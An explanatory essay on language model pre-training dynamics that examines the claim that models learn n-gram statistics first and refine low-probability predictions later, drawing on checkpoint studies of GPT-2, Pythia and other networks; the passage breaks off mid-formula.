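# Do language models learn n-grams first and refine the tail later?

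## The claim, and the ideas needed to test it

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The large models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. They learn a great deal in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which they only predict the next word, across trillions of words of text. A network's output is random when pre-training starts, but by the end it can write a grammatical paragraph, name the author of a novel and do some arithmetic. Researchers can save copies of the network during pre-training and compare them to see what it learns first and what it learns later.

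Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, suggested that language model learning "might be characterized" as "early n-gram learning, then gradual refinement of the tail n-gram probabilities". An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and n-gram learning means learning which word tends to follow the previous few. In their account, the later refinement draws on longer contexts and subtler abilities, such as world knowledge and reasoning. This suggestion appears in the discussion near the end of the paper, where it summarizes several results.

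### Prediction, loss and surprisal

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. The pieces tend to be smaller in other languages. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. They illustrate prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut to four words for illustration, a model might assign probabilities for the next word of 0.44 to *all*, 0.33 to *the*, 0.15 to *your* and 0.08 to *that*.

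Suppose the text in fact continues with *all*. The usual score for the prediction is its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(token | context)

P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The logarithm is base two, so the score is in bits, and each halving of P adds one bit. *All* scores 1.2 bits, and *that* would have scored 3.6. A token with probability 1 scores zero. A network that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens scores 15.6 bits on every token, which is roughly where training begins.

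The loss, which pre-training reduces, is the average surprisal over many tokens. The chapter *Large Language Models* in the same textbook describes the procedure. At each position, the network receives the true preceding text, even if its earlier predictions were wrong, and produces probabilities for the next token. The training program takes the negative log probability of the actual next token and averages this over a batch of text. For every weight (an adjustable number in the network), it calculates which direction of change would lower the average. It then completes one training step by shifting all the weights slightly in those directions.

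A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a given training step. A researcher can run the same sentence through a series of checkpoints and plot how the surprisal of one word changes from the randomly initialized model to the finished one. Chang and colleagues saved 222 checkpoints in each training run, 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart at the end.

Surprisal is a convenient but blunt measure, as Chang and colleagues concede. Most sentences could continue in several ways, so the lowest attainable surprisal is usually above zero, and nobody knows its exact value. Also, two checkpoints can give a word the same probability for different reasons, one because the word is frequent and the other because it fits the meaning of the passage.

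### Prediction by counting

The simplest language models contain no neural network at all. An n-gram model uses only the previous n−1 tokens as its context and gets its probabilities by counting in a body of text, the corpus:

P(token | context) = count(context, token) / count(context)

The numerator is the number of times the token immediately follows the context, and the denominator is the number of times the context occurs. A unigram model (n = 1) has an empty context, so the formula reduces to the token's share of the corpus. A bigram model (n = 2) uses one preceding token, and a trigram model (n = 3) uses two.

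Take a corpus of three sentences, sixteen words in all, and treat each word as a token:

- the cook ate the rice
- the guest ate the soup
- a child boiled rice and soup

How probable is *soup* as the next word of "the guest ate the"?

| Model | Context | Count with *soup* / count of context | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | none | 2 / 16 | 0.125 | 3 bits |
| Bigram | the | 1 / 4 | 0.25 | 2 bits |
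| Trigram | ate the | 1 / 2 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 4-gram | guest ate the | 1 / 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

Each extra word of context lowers the average surprisal, but on real text the reductions shrink quickly. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a textbook chapter, counts n-grams in 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal and tests the resulting models on another 1.5 million. It reports perplexities of 962 for the unigram model, 170 for the bigram and 109 for the trigram. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits, so these figures convert to about 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits per word.

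The perfect score in the last row of the table is suspect because it rests on a single sentence. After "the cook ate the", the same 4-gram model assigns *rice* a probability of 1 and *soup* a probability of 0, so *soup* has infinite surprisal, even though a cook may well eat soup. After "the child ate the", the model can't assign a probability to any next word, because the context *child ate the* never occurs and the formula divides zero by zero.

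The usual fix is backoff, which drops the oldest word of the context and tries again. For the child, this means replacing *child ate the* with *ate the*, which gives *soup* a probability of 1/2. Versions differ in when they shorten the context. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) backs off only if the corpus lacks the whole context, so *soup* still gets 0 after *cook ate the*. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes the more common rule, which also shortens a context that does occur if the token in question never follows it. Under that rule, *soup* after *cook ate the* gets 1/2 from the shorter context while *rice* keeps its 1, so the probabilities add up to more than 1. Katz backoff, the method in the 2024 study, therefore takes a little probability away from the continuations that did occur. A cruder variant, called stupid backoff, multiplies the shorter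 context's value by a constant such as 0.4 and doesn't produce a proper probability distribution.

### Why n stays small

A larger corpus delays the problem but doesn't remove it, because each extra word of context multiplies the number of possible n-grams by the size of the vocabulary. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them distinct. Jurafsky and Martin calculate that this vocabulary allows 844 million pairs and about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences. Almost all of those sequences have a count of zero, including many that Shakespeare could have written. After "It cannot be", a 4-gram model of the plays has six words to choose from, and one line it generates this way is copied directly from *King John*.

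Web-scale corpora help less than one might expect. Liu and colleagues built an index of 360 billion tokens that can find matches of any length. For each token in a sample of other documents, they looked up the longest run of immediately preceding text that occurs in the index. The median was six tokens, so in half of all cases the preceding seven tokens appear nowhere in the index. A 5-gram model gave the true token more than half of the probability 29% of the time, and a model that always used the longest available match did so 47% of the time. A plain table of 5-gram counts for 1.4 trillion tokens would also take up 28 terabytes, but a good index avoids the need for one.

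Even with an index, counting carries nothing over from one context to another unless the words are identical. In the toy corpus, counts for *guest ate the* don't help predict what follows *visitor ate the* or *guest devoured the*. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, illustrate this with two sentences that have probably never occurred anywhere. One describes a pond in a park, full to the brim with Diet Coke, and the other is a garble of half-words. Both have a whole-sentence count of zero, yet any reader of English would call the first far more probable. Neural networks can do better because they give similar internal representations to words that occur in similar contexts.

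Current models condition on tens or hundreds of thousands of words. They cannot be using counts to handle the far end of such a context. If the 2024 description is right, a network starts out predicting much as a count-based model would and moves away from that during a single training run.

### Two meanings of "tail"

Researchers use "tail" for two different things, and much of the claim's later half depends on which is meant.

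Sometimes "the tail" means rare sequences, the words and n-grams that seldom occur in the training text. LeBrun and colleagues describe a heavy tail of events that are individually improbable but together make up a good part of the language. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, apply the word to rare facts, small languages and specialist fields. At other times, "the tail" means the many unlikely tokens at the bottom of a single prediction, when every possible next token is ranked by probability. The chapter *Large Language Models* uses this sense to explain why sampling from a model's full list of next tokens produces odd sentences. Badhe and colleagues use both senses in their survey.

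The arithmetic of n-grams shows how the two can come apart:

P(context, token) = P(context) × P(token | context)

A sequence can be rare because its context is rare, or because its last token is an unlikely continuation. In the toy corpus, *guest ate* and *the soup* each occur once, so they are equally rare. But *guest* occurs only once and *ate* follows it, so *ate* has probability 1 in that context (0 bits). *The* occurs four times and *soup* follows it once, so *soup* has probability 1/4 (2 bits).

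Real text has many uncommon tokens that are easy to predict from the last few tokens, and many ordinary ones that are hard to predict that way. Liu and colleagues note that matching n-grams works well for finishing names. For example, "inity" is an uncommon token but a safe guess after "educated at Tr". Chang and colleagues give an example of an ordinary word that is hard to predict, from an advertisement for software named fastlane. The text reads "handles tedious tasks so fast", and the next token is "lane". That is a very poor guess from the last few tokens alone, and only the product's name, earlier in the passage, makes it a reasonable one.

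It is unclear whether Chang and colleagues use "tail" to mean unlikely continuations or rare sequences. Their introduction has "low probability n-gram predictions" where the discussion has "tail", and they measure 5-gram probability as the conditional probability of the last token given the four before it. This suggests they mean unlikely continuations. But they also warn in the discussion that infrequent terms from medicine, law and finance probably need extensive pre-training, which is a concern about rare sequences. Anyone who tests the claim has to choose one sense or test both.

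Rare sequences are hard to study because small counts are unreliable. Riis computes that a word with a true frequency of one in 100,000 has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100,000 words. LeBrun and colleagues avoided this problem by making a language whose probabilities they knew. They trained one network on sentences from the web, treated its output as the language, and trained further networks on a million sentences of that output. These networks gave too little probability to new sentences from the language, especially the less probable ones. More training data reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it. Trained models therefore still have a tail to refine, but we can't tell from this result which tail it is, since a sentence may have low probability because it contains rare words, words that are unlikely in context, or both.

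### Five statements in one

The claim packs together five statements, and some could be true while others are false.

**Early predictions match n-grams of rising length.** This claim is only about the network's outputs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) describes the pattern as overfitting. For a while, the network's probabilities follow those of a bigram model more closely than they did before or will afterwards, then the same happens with trigrams, and so on. The later drop in similarity matters because any improving network will grow more like unigram, bigram and trigram models for a time, since these models agree about many words and are all partly right about the language. A series of separate peaks in similarity is much less likely to arise by accident. Peaks in the wrong order, no peaks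 at all, or an order that depended on the random starting weights would count against the claim.

**The network really uses such statistics.** Showing this takes more than outputs that resemble n-gram predictions. A network might give *soup* a high probability after *ate the* because it has stored how often *soup* follows those words, or because it has grouped soup with other foods and verbs of eating with foods in general. The two mechanisms would give similar predictions after *ate the* but different ones after *devoured the*. In their review of earlier work, Michaelov and colleagues distinguish correlations between outputs and n-gram probabilities from evidence of neurons and circuits inside trained networks that respond to particular n-grams or compute bigram predictions. It would count against the claim if researchers altered the n-gram statistics of the training text and the early predictions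 did not change to match, or if the network's internal parts were doing something else while its outputs looked like bigrams.

**Later learning is gradual.** In most training runs the loss falls smoothly, but that doesn't show that individual tokens improve gradually. Suppose each of a thousand tokens drops from 10 bits to 2 in a single step, at moments spread evenly over training. The average falls by 0.008 bits at a time, which looks smooth on a plot. The title of *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) describes this situation. Chang and colleagues report sudden rises and falls in the surprisal of single tokens, so they can hardly mean that every token improves slowly. The charitable reading is that the overall improvement is spread over a long stretch of training. A sharp drop in the average loss after the n-gram phase would count against that reading, as would an ability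 that appeared all at once across many kinds of text. Jumps in single tokens at different times would not, though "gradual" would then describe only the average.

**Later learning is mainly about the tail.** One reason to expect this for rare sequences is that, as Badhe and colleagues point out, a fact's average effect on the weight updates is proportional to its frequency in the training text, so a fact that is a hundred times rarer has a hundredth of the effect. The direct test is to measure which tokens account for the total fall in loss after the n-gram phase. If most of the fall came from frequent words in unsurprising places, the claim would be false, even if rare items had improved too. A rival description is that late learning is ordered by distance, with tokens that depend on more distant context learned later. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* measures, for each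 token, the shortest context that recovers 90% of the performance the model reaches with the full context. It reports that tokens which need longer contexts are learned later on average, up to and including those that need more than 256 tokens. Distance and rarity are separate properties, since a token can depend on something said three paragraphs earlier without being rare.

**Facts and reasoning belong to that later part.** Chang and colleagues did not measure either. They rely on earlier work with models that fill in blanks, which learned syntax early and world knowledge and reasoning later and less stably. The statement is hard to check because some facts are n-grams. Jurafsky and Martin give "The square root of 4 is" as a sentence from which a model could learn some mathematics, but if those words appear often enough in the corpus, a 5-gram model will predict the 2 by counting, without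 any arithmetic. A fair test therefore needs questions whose answers do not appear next to the same few words in the training text. The statement would be wrong if a network could answer such questions while its predictions still followed bigrams. It would also be wrong, though less obviously, if the network learned facts and reasoning late but this had nothing to do with rare sequences or unlikely continuations.

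## Five small GPT-2 models followed token by token: where the claim comes from

### Earlier signs of the pattern

Well before 2024, researchers had seen networks learn short-range patterns first. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained networks to predict *War and Peace* and the Linux source code one character at a time. These included LSTMs, which process text in order and carry a running memory forward. For comparison, they trained simpler networks that were given only the last few characters. At the start of training, the LSTM's predictions were closest to those of the network given one character, then to those of the networks given two, three and four characters in turn.

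The experiment compared the LSTM with other neural networks, not with tables of counts. With one or two characters of context, these networks did almost exactly as well as count-based models, but with four they did noticeably worse (a loss of 1.45 against 1.31 on *War and Peace*). So the experiment shows the LSTM using longer and longer stretches of text, which is close to n-gram learning but not quite the same.

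In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) compared networks' predictions of individual words with real n-gram counts. They tracked how well four networks predicted 611 words from a checklist that researchers use to record young children's vocabulary. Two of the networks were LSTMs and two were transformers, the design behind current chatbots, which can draw directly on any token in their context. A word's frequency in the training text explained 91 to 94% of the variation in when a network learned it, compared with about 1% in children. The networks learned *the* and *of* early, and *giraffe* and *popsicle* late.

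To compare the networks with n-gram models, Chang and Bergen used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(token) × log₂ [P(token) / Q(token)]

Here P is the n-gram model's probability for each possible token, Q is the network's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two agree completely. All four networks approached the unigram probabilities, then moved away from them while still approaching the bigram probabilities, and later moved away from those too. The continued approach to the bigram probabilities is the evidence of bigram learning, since the overlap between unigram and bigram models could account for the rest.

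Early in training, the LSTM's surprisal for *lollipop* moved toward its unigram value, even though that was worse than random guessing. The word is so rare that guessing evenly across the vocabulary would give it a higher probability than its actual frequency in the text. Since the LSTM made *lollipop* less probable even where it was the right answer, it must have been fitting raw frequencies. Transformers went through the same two stages, which is more surprising because nothing in their design favours the neighbouring token at the start of training.

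Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, found a less orderly start to training. They trained small versions of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, and tested them on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, with a thousand sentence pairs for each. A model gets a pair right if it gives the good sentence ("Galileo had talked to Bell") a higher probability than the bad one ("This car had talked to Bell"). They then correlated each checkpoint's 67 scores with those of simpler models.

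The networks strongly resembled a unigram model at first, but that resemblance soon dropped. Early in training, though, they resembled bag-of-words models more than n-gram models. The researchers made the bag-of-words models by altering GPT-2 networks to register which words came before but not their order. The n-gram models became the better match only later, with the bigram model closest, and then that resemblance faded too. On grammar, then, a young network seems to use several preceding words loosely before it uses the last one or two exactly, which doesn't fit a strict progression from unigrams to bigrams to trigrams.

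Some of the grammar scores also got worse with training. In one test, the model chooses between a plain pronoun such as *she* and a reflexive such as *herself*, and always choosing the plain pronoun earns full marks. An n-gram model can easily learn to do this. Choshen and colleagues take the early success and later decline on such tests as further evidence that the networks start out like n-gram models.

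### Five runs and a million tokens

All of this work averaged over a word, a test or a whole text. Chang and colleagues instead followed single tokens in their sentences. They trained five copies of GPT-2 with 124 million weights each, using different random starting weights and a different ordering of the training text for each copy. The training text was 5.1 billion tokens from English web pages. Each training step used 256 sequences of 128 tokens, so a run of a million steps covered 33 billion tokens, or about six passes through the text. The researchers then drew 100,000 sequences from pages they had held back and picked ten tokens in each. They measured each token's surprisal at 222 checkpoints in each of the five runs, which gave more than a billion surprisals.

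A sequence of 128 tokens is about a hundred words at most, so the "longform coherent text" that Chang and colleagues describe can only be a few sentences long. Each model had been through all its training text once by about step 156,000, and the other 84% of the run was training on repeated text. The models weren't trained on the test passages, so memorizing those exact passages can't explain an improvement on them. But a large model that sees most of its text only once might develop differently.

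### What the models wrote

Chang and colleagues had the models complete 100 fragments of text at several checkpoints. These are continuations of the words "This is":

| Step | Tokens read | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 469 gush liqueur Defense trophies Jakarta Sale Berlin … |
| 100 | 3.3 million | , , … |
| 1,000 | 33 million | a few of the first of the same of the world's the most … |
| 10,000 | 330 million | a great way to make a difference in your life. |
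| 100,000 | 3.3 billion | a very important part of … getting your business off the ground. |
| 1,000,000 | 33 billion | a great opportunity to own a beautiful home in … North Vancouver. |

At step 100, the models' output was 99.8% *the*, commas and full stops. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first", and 71.1% contained it at least twice. By step 10,000 most completions were coherent sentences, but 10.8% still contained the same three-word phrase three or more times. That share fell to 6.0% at step 100,000 and 4.7% at the end of training, when the models could stay coherent over several sentences.

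The samples make the early models look more primitive than they were, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.3. This setting raises every probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a token that was four times as likely as another becomes about a hundred times as likely. At a temperature of 1, a model that had learned only the word frequencies of English, and learned them perfectly, would write a jumble of common and uncommon words. At 0.3 it would write little except *the* and punctuation. The 99.8% is therefore expected from a unigram stage, but it doesn't mean that the model had learned only three tokens. Similarly, Choshen and colleagues note that their networks had begun to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones at a stage when such models typically repeat a single word, since context can change which of two similar sentences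 a model rates as more probable long before it changes the most probable next word.

### Peaks in similarity

The stronger evidence for an n-gram phase comes from the surprisals. At each checkpoint, Chang and colleagues correlated the model's surprisals with those of n-gram models built from the same training text. The correlation peaked first with the unigram model, at around step 1,000, and then with the 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models in turn. Michaelov and colleagues later found a similar sequence in other kinds of network.

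The five runs were also most like one another around step 1,000. Their agreement then fell to a low point near the 5-gram peak and rose again for the rest of training, though the correlation between any two runs stayed above 0.95 throughout. Agreement probably dipped because the runs all learn the same word frequencies but can each learn to use context in a different partial way.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, saw the same dip, on a larger scale, in Pythia, a family of public models with saved checkpoints. Runs that differed only in their random seed became more similar until about step 256, while they were fitting word frequencies. They then diverged until about step 2,000 and slowly converged again. The smallest models never really reconverged, and on infrequent tokens the runs ended up further apart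 than they had started. Chang and colleagues write that models "eventually converge to similar solutions", but this seems less true of rare tokens than of common ones.

Fehlauer and colleagues measured similarity by KL divergence because they distrust correlations between surprisals. If one unigram model is much more confident than another, the two give very different probabilities, yet their surprisals correlate almost perfectly. Similarly, a peak in correlation with a 4-gram model shows that the network assigns high and low surprisal to the same tokens as the 4-gram model, but not that the two give similar probabilities. Chang and Bergen's KL results compare the probabilities directly for unigrams and bigrams, but for 3-grams to 5-grams the 2024 study has only correlations.

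A more basic worry is that the peaks might reflect only overall quality. A 3-gram model predicts better than a bigram model, and a 4-gram model better still. An improving network will match the quality of each in turn, and perhaps any two models of equal quality make similar predictions. Choshen and colleagues did find that two neural networks' grammar scores correlated most strongly when their average accuracy was about equal. But when they compared networks with a 5-gram model, the correlation at equal accuracy was neither high nor the highest they found. This makes it harder to dismiss the n-gram peaks as a side effect of equal quality. It also means that a network can rank tokens much as a 5-gram model does and still judge grammar quite differently.

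The exact steps at which the peaks occur are less reliable than their order. Chang and colleagues gradually raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, over the first 10,000 steps, and the unigram peak falls well inside that period. Fehlauer and colleagues caution that such a warm-up may distort what is observed early in training.

### Five numbers for each curve

For the rest of the study, Chang and colleagues summarized each token's learning curve with a few numbers. Because the raw surprisals fluctuate, they first fitted a smooth curve to them, with training steps on a logarithmic scale.

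Final surprisal is the average over the last quarter of training, and late variability is the standard deviation over the same period. The age of acquisition is the point at which the smoothed curve first gets halfway from random guessing to its lowest value. Forgettability is the sum of the rises in the smoothed curve. Variability across runs is the average squared distance between the five runs' curves for the same token.

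Suppose a curve starts at 15.6 bits, drops to 6, climbs back to 9 and then settles at 4. The age of acquisition is the step at which the curve first passes 9.8, halfway between 15.6 and 4. The forgettability is 3 bits, the rise from 6 to 9. It would also be 3 bits if the curve had stayed at 9, so the measure does not distinguish a temporary setback from a lasting one.

Chang and colleagues found 269 tokens that were among both the 5% most forgettable and the 5% with the lowest final surprisal. For 92% of them, surprisal rose suddenly by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. Tokens with higher final surprisal tended to be more forgettable (a correlation of 0.62), but age of acquisition was only weakly correlated with forgettability (0.14).

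### What predicts a token's curve

Chang and colleagues then used linear regressions to test which properties of a token and its context predict these numbers. They started with the token's frequency and added other properties one at a time, measuring how much each one increased R², the share of the variation that the regression explains. They added the token's 5-gram probability second. Frequent tokens tend to have high 5-gram probabilities (correlation 0.63), so the researchers first removed the part of the 5-gram probability that frequency could predict. This means that the R² for frequency includes any variation that both properties could explain.

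| Measure | R² from frequency alone | Added by 5-gram probability | R² from all six properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | 0.268 | 0.325 | 0.612 |
| Late variability | 0.248 | 0.050 | 0.315 |
| Age of acquisition | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.781 |
| Forgettability | 0.083 | 0.149 | 0.272 |
| Variability across runs | 0.195 | 0.042 | 0.281 |

Frequency explains 76% of the variation in age of acquisition, but much of this follows from how age of acquisition is defined. A token that ends training at a surprisal of 4 bits, for example, counts as acquired when its surprisal falls to the halfway mark of 9.8 bits. If it makes up more than about one in 900 tokens of the text, its unigram surprisal is below 9.8 bits, so it counts as acquired as soon as the model has learned word frequencies. A rarer token with the same final surprisal is acquired only once the model can use context. Given a unigram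 stage, frequent tokens must therefore be acquired early, so the 76% is not independent support for the claim.

5-gram probability contributes very little to age of acquisition, and tokens with *higher* 5-gram probability came slightly later, although one would expect an easy continuation to come sooner. Chang and colleagues attribute this to tokens that the models never really learn. For example, a token that starts at 15.6 bits, dips to 15 in the first few hundred steps and then gets worse passes the halfway mark between its starting and lowest values, 15.3 bits, almost at once. A token that eventually gets down to 2 bits has to reach 8.8 to count as acquired.

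Among the tokens with the lowest 1% of 5-gram probabilities, 122 were also in the earliest 1% for age of acquisition. For 89% of these, surprisal reached its lowest point within the first 1,000 steps and later rose by more than 2.5 bits. For 96%, the model never did more than 5% better than random guessing. A low age of acquisition can therefore mean that the model stopped improving on a token early, so anyone who uses the measure should also look at the final surprisal.

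For forgettability, by contrast, frequency alone explains 8% of the variation, and 5-gram probability adds another 15%, even though the variation they both explain is counted under frequency. So whether a token is an unlikely continuation seems to matter more than whether it is rare. A common word in an unexpected place is more likely to be forgotten than a rare word-ending that nearly always follows the same few tokens.

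The other four properties were the length of the context, how common its words were, the variety of contexts in which the token appears, and its part of speech. None added more than 0.03 to any R². The models were slightly more prone to forget nouns than verbs. Pieces of a word after the first had low final surprisals but high forgettability.

### When surprisal rises

The term "forgetting" comes from an earlier paper. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) followed single tokens in Meta's OPT models and used the term for tokens whose perplexity showed a significant upward trend from a given checkpoint to the end of training. In a footnote, Chang and colleagues warn that the model may not have lost anything when this happens, since its new predictions may fit the language better as a whole even though they make that token less likely.

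The curve for their fastlane example, in which *lane* follows "so fast", showed relatively strong forgetting. A plausible explanation is that as a model learns how English sentences usually continue after "so fast", it shifts probability to words like *that*. This would improve its predictions almost everywhere but worsen them in the fastlane advertisement. The researchers did not check whether this happened, and they couldn't have with surprisal alone, because they would have needed to see which words gained the probability that *lane* lost.

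In other cases the loss is real. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained very small transformers (11.5 million weights) on web text and tested whether they gave *she* a higher probability than *he* after openings with a female name, such as "Sue cried because". In one run, the model was right on 94% of the test items at step 925 but on almost none by the end of training, at step 4,400, although the training text still contained the evidence for the rule. It had reverted to *he*, the more common pronoun in the text overall. On simple children's stories, where a girl's name is often followed by *she*, the models kept the rule in all nine runs.

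Li and Sreedhar also edited the training text. When they replaced *she* with *he* after girls' names throughout the stories, the models lost the rule in all three runs. But adding many supporting sentences to the web text did not bring the rule back, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

These models first used context to override a general frequency and then went back to following the frequency, which does not fit well with steady refinement. The effect may be limited to small models. In Pythia, the rule also appeared early and then collapsed in the smaller models, most severely in the smallest, but not in those with 410 million weights or more. The models in the 2024 study have 124 million weights, which puts them in the range where such losses are possible.

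### Does some learning depend on earlier learning?

Chang and colleagues found that a token's curve often had peaks and dips in the same places in all five runs. They compared a token's curve from one run with the curves from another. In the median case, the same token's curve in the other run was closer than those of 99.93% of the other tokens.

From this they argue that some kinds of learning are possible only after others. The training text at every step is a random sample from the same source, and each run read it in a different order. If *lane* suddenly becomes more or less predictable at about the same step in every run, the cause can't be a particular passage the models had just read or a change in the kind of text. Instead, the network must have acquired something by that step that made the change possible.

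The argument is good within its limits, but the 99.93% figure supports it less than it appears to. Most pairs of tokens differ in frequency and in final surprisal, which is enough to keep their curves apart. Two runs could therefore place a token's curves close together by this measure even if the sudden changes came at different times. The forgettability scores are better evidence because they correlate at 0.79 between runs, but they also leave out the timing of the changes.

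Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, measured when models could first complete simple patterns, for example by repeating a sequence from earlier in the text. In ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, the ability appeared suddenly but at different steps in different runs, and in some runs of the smaller models it never appeared. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. So the five GPT-2 runs may have been alike in most of their changes, but different runs do not always learn the same ability at similar times.

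The same experiments also support the idea of dependence by showing that a sudden gain in prediction can require particular parts of the network. A transformer has many attention heads, components that determine how much the network draws on each earlier token. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task and inserted them into the previous checkpoint, which could not. The earlier checkpoint then gained most of the ability. For repetition, the model needed both a head that looked at the previous token and one that copied.

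A fixed order of learning is not evidence that one ability depends on another. Evanson (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 GPT-2 models and evaluated them throughout training on 96 tests of grammar and meaning. The models tended to master the skills in the same order, but they learned them in parallel at different speeds, and even the last skills to be mastered improved from the first steps. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and say only that *some* abilities must wait for others, without identifying which. They also mention the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, as a possible factor. All five runs raised and lowered the learning rate on the same schedule, which could produce changes at the same step without one ability depending on another.

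### From the results to the claim

Chang and colleagues combine three of these results to conclude that language models learn n-grams first and refine the tail later. The models match n-gram models of increasing length early in training, and they write coherent text of some length only later. They are also less likely to forget tokens with high n-gram probability, so the researchers infer that changes during training have larger effects on n-grams with low probability.

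The first half of the claim, that models learn n-grams first, follows fairly directly from the study if it is about the models' outputs. The bag-of-words result complicates it, but that result concerns grammar tests, not next-token probabilities. The study doesn't show that the models store or use n-gram statistics, because the researchers did not look inside the models or alter the training text.

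The step from forgetting to late refinement is weaker, because forgettability counts rises at any point in training. Many hopeless tokens reached their best value during the unigram stage, so part of their later rise may just reflect the model leaving that stage. Late variability does isolate late training, but it depends more on frequency than on 5-gram probability, the reverse of forgettability. Frequency explains 25% of it, and 5-gram probability adds only 5%. If "the tail" means unlikely continuations, forgettability supports the claim, but late variability adds little support. Late variability is the better evidence if the tail means rare tokens. The regressions credit the overlap between the two predictors to frequency, which could account for part of this contrast, but the study does not settle which tail changes late in training.

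A token's surprisal can fluctuate a lot during training without contributing anything to the fall in average loss. Chang and colleagues could have used their surprisal data to work out which tokens accounted for the later improvement, but they did not report this.

The results give even less support for "gradual", since the study didn't measure how gradual the later learning was. They also give little evidence that longer context explains the refinement. Tokens with more text before them had lower final surprisals, but context length added only 0.007 to R² for final surprisal and 0.001 for age of acquisition. This is a poor test because it counts the tokens available to the model, not the ones it used. The study's best evidence for longer context is probably the sampled text, but those samples are short.

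Besides noting that surprisal is a coarse measure, the researchers point out that they studied only one model size and one amount of text. They expect larger models to learn some tokens late in training that small models never learn. They hope that the whole training history of a small model resembles the early training of a large one.

Xia and colleagues compared OPT models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and found that models of different sizes made similar predictions when their overall perplexity was similar. They also picked out tokens that a model with 1.3 billion parameters got worse at predicting after the first tenth of training. Larger models also got worse at predicting these tokens, but then improved. The five GPT-2 models may therefore have forgotten some things that a larger model would have gone on to relearn.

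## The same order in 1,418 checkpoints of three kinds of network

We can't tell from five runs of one small model whether the order of learning comes from GPT-2's design, its training text or next-word prediction itself. Michaelov and colleagues looked for the same peaks in a much wider range of networks, using 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion weights.

### The networks and the test words

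Most of the checkpoints come from Pythia, which has ten sizes, all trained on a 300-billion-token collection called The Pile. The five smallest sizes have ten runs each. A second group, Open-GPT2, has eight GPT-2 models with 117 or 345 million weights, trained on a collection of web pages called OpenWebText.

The researchers trained a third group of models themselves to compare designs: six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models, all with 130 to 169 million weights. Mamba and RWKV rely on a running memory, as LSTMs do. The three designs split text into the same tokens and read the same passages of OpenWebText at the same steps. Each run lasted only 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens.

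The researchers tested the checkpoints on natural sentences from the web. In each sentence, they picked a word at random from the fifth word onwards and measured the probability each checkpoint gave it, given the words before it. They excluded every sentence that occurred in either training text, so a model couldn't do well by memorizing it. This left about 117,000 words for the two experiments.

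Each test word also had to be a single token for every model, and no sentence could contain a capitalized word after the first. These filters remove nearly all names and many rare words, and the context is never longer than one sentence. The experiments therefore cover ordinary English well but reveal little about rare facts or distant context.

For comparison, the researchers counted sequences of one to five words in each model's training text and used stupid backoff for sequences that never occurred. They counted words instead of tokens because Pythia and GPT-2 split text differently.

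### The correlations

At each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues correlated the network's log probabilities for the test words (surprisals with the sign reversed) with those of the five n-gram models. In every kind of network, the correlation peaked first with the unigram model, then with the bigram model, and so on up to the 5-gram model. In Pythia, the bigram and trigram peaks came at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens.

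The correlation with short n-grams then fell, and it fell further in larger models. Small models ended up about as close to the longer n-grams as large ones did, but stayed closer to the short ones. The researchers suggest that small networks may have to rely on short n-grams because they lack the capacity to learn more complex relations between words.

The 18 matched models made very similar predictions. From step 80, when each had trained on about 42 million tokens, the correlation between any two models' predictions at the same step was at least 0.93, even when their designs handled context very differently. But these were small models trained on only 2 billion tokens, and their predictions early in training may be similar because all of them are still fitting word frequencies. We don't know whether the predictions of a large transformer and a large Mamba model would be as similar after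 hundreds of billions of tokens.

The timing was less consistent than the order. Larger Pythia models generally went through the sequence earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two Open-GPT2 models went through it later. The models trained on OpenWebText needed fewer steps than Pythia, although each of their steps contained only a quarter as many tokens. The pace must therefore depend on more than the amount of training text.

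### One formula for every checkpoint

Separate correlations are hard to interpret because the predictors overlap. In their second experiment, Michaelov and colleagues therefore used a regression to separate them:

log P(network) = a + b₁ × log P(unigram) + b₅ × log P(5-gram) + bₛ × similarity

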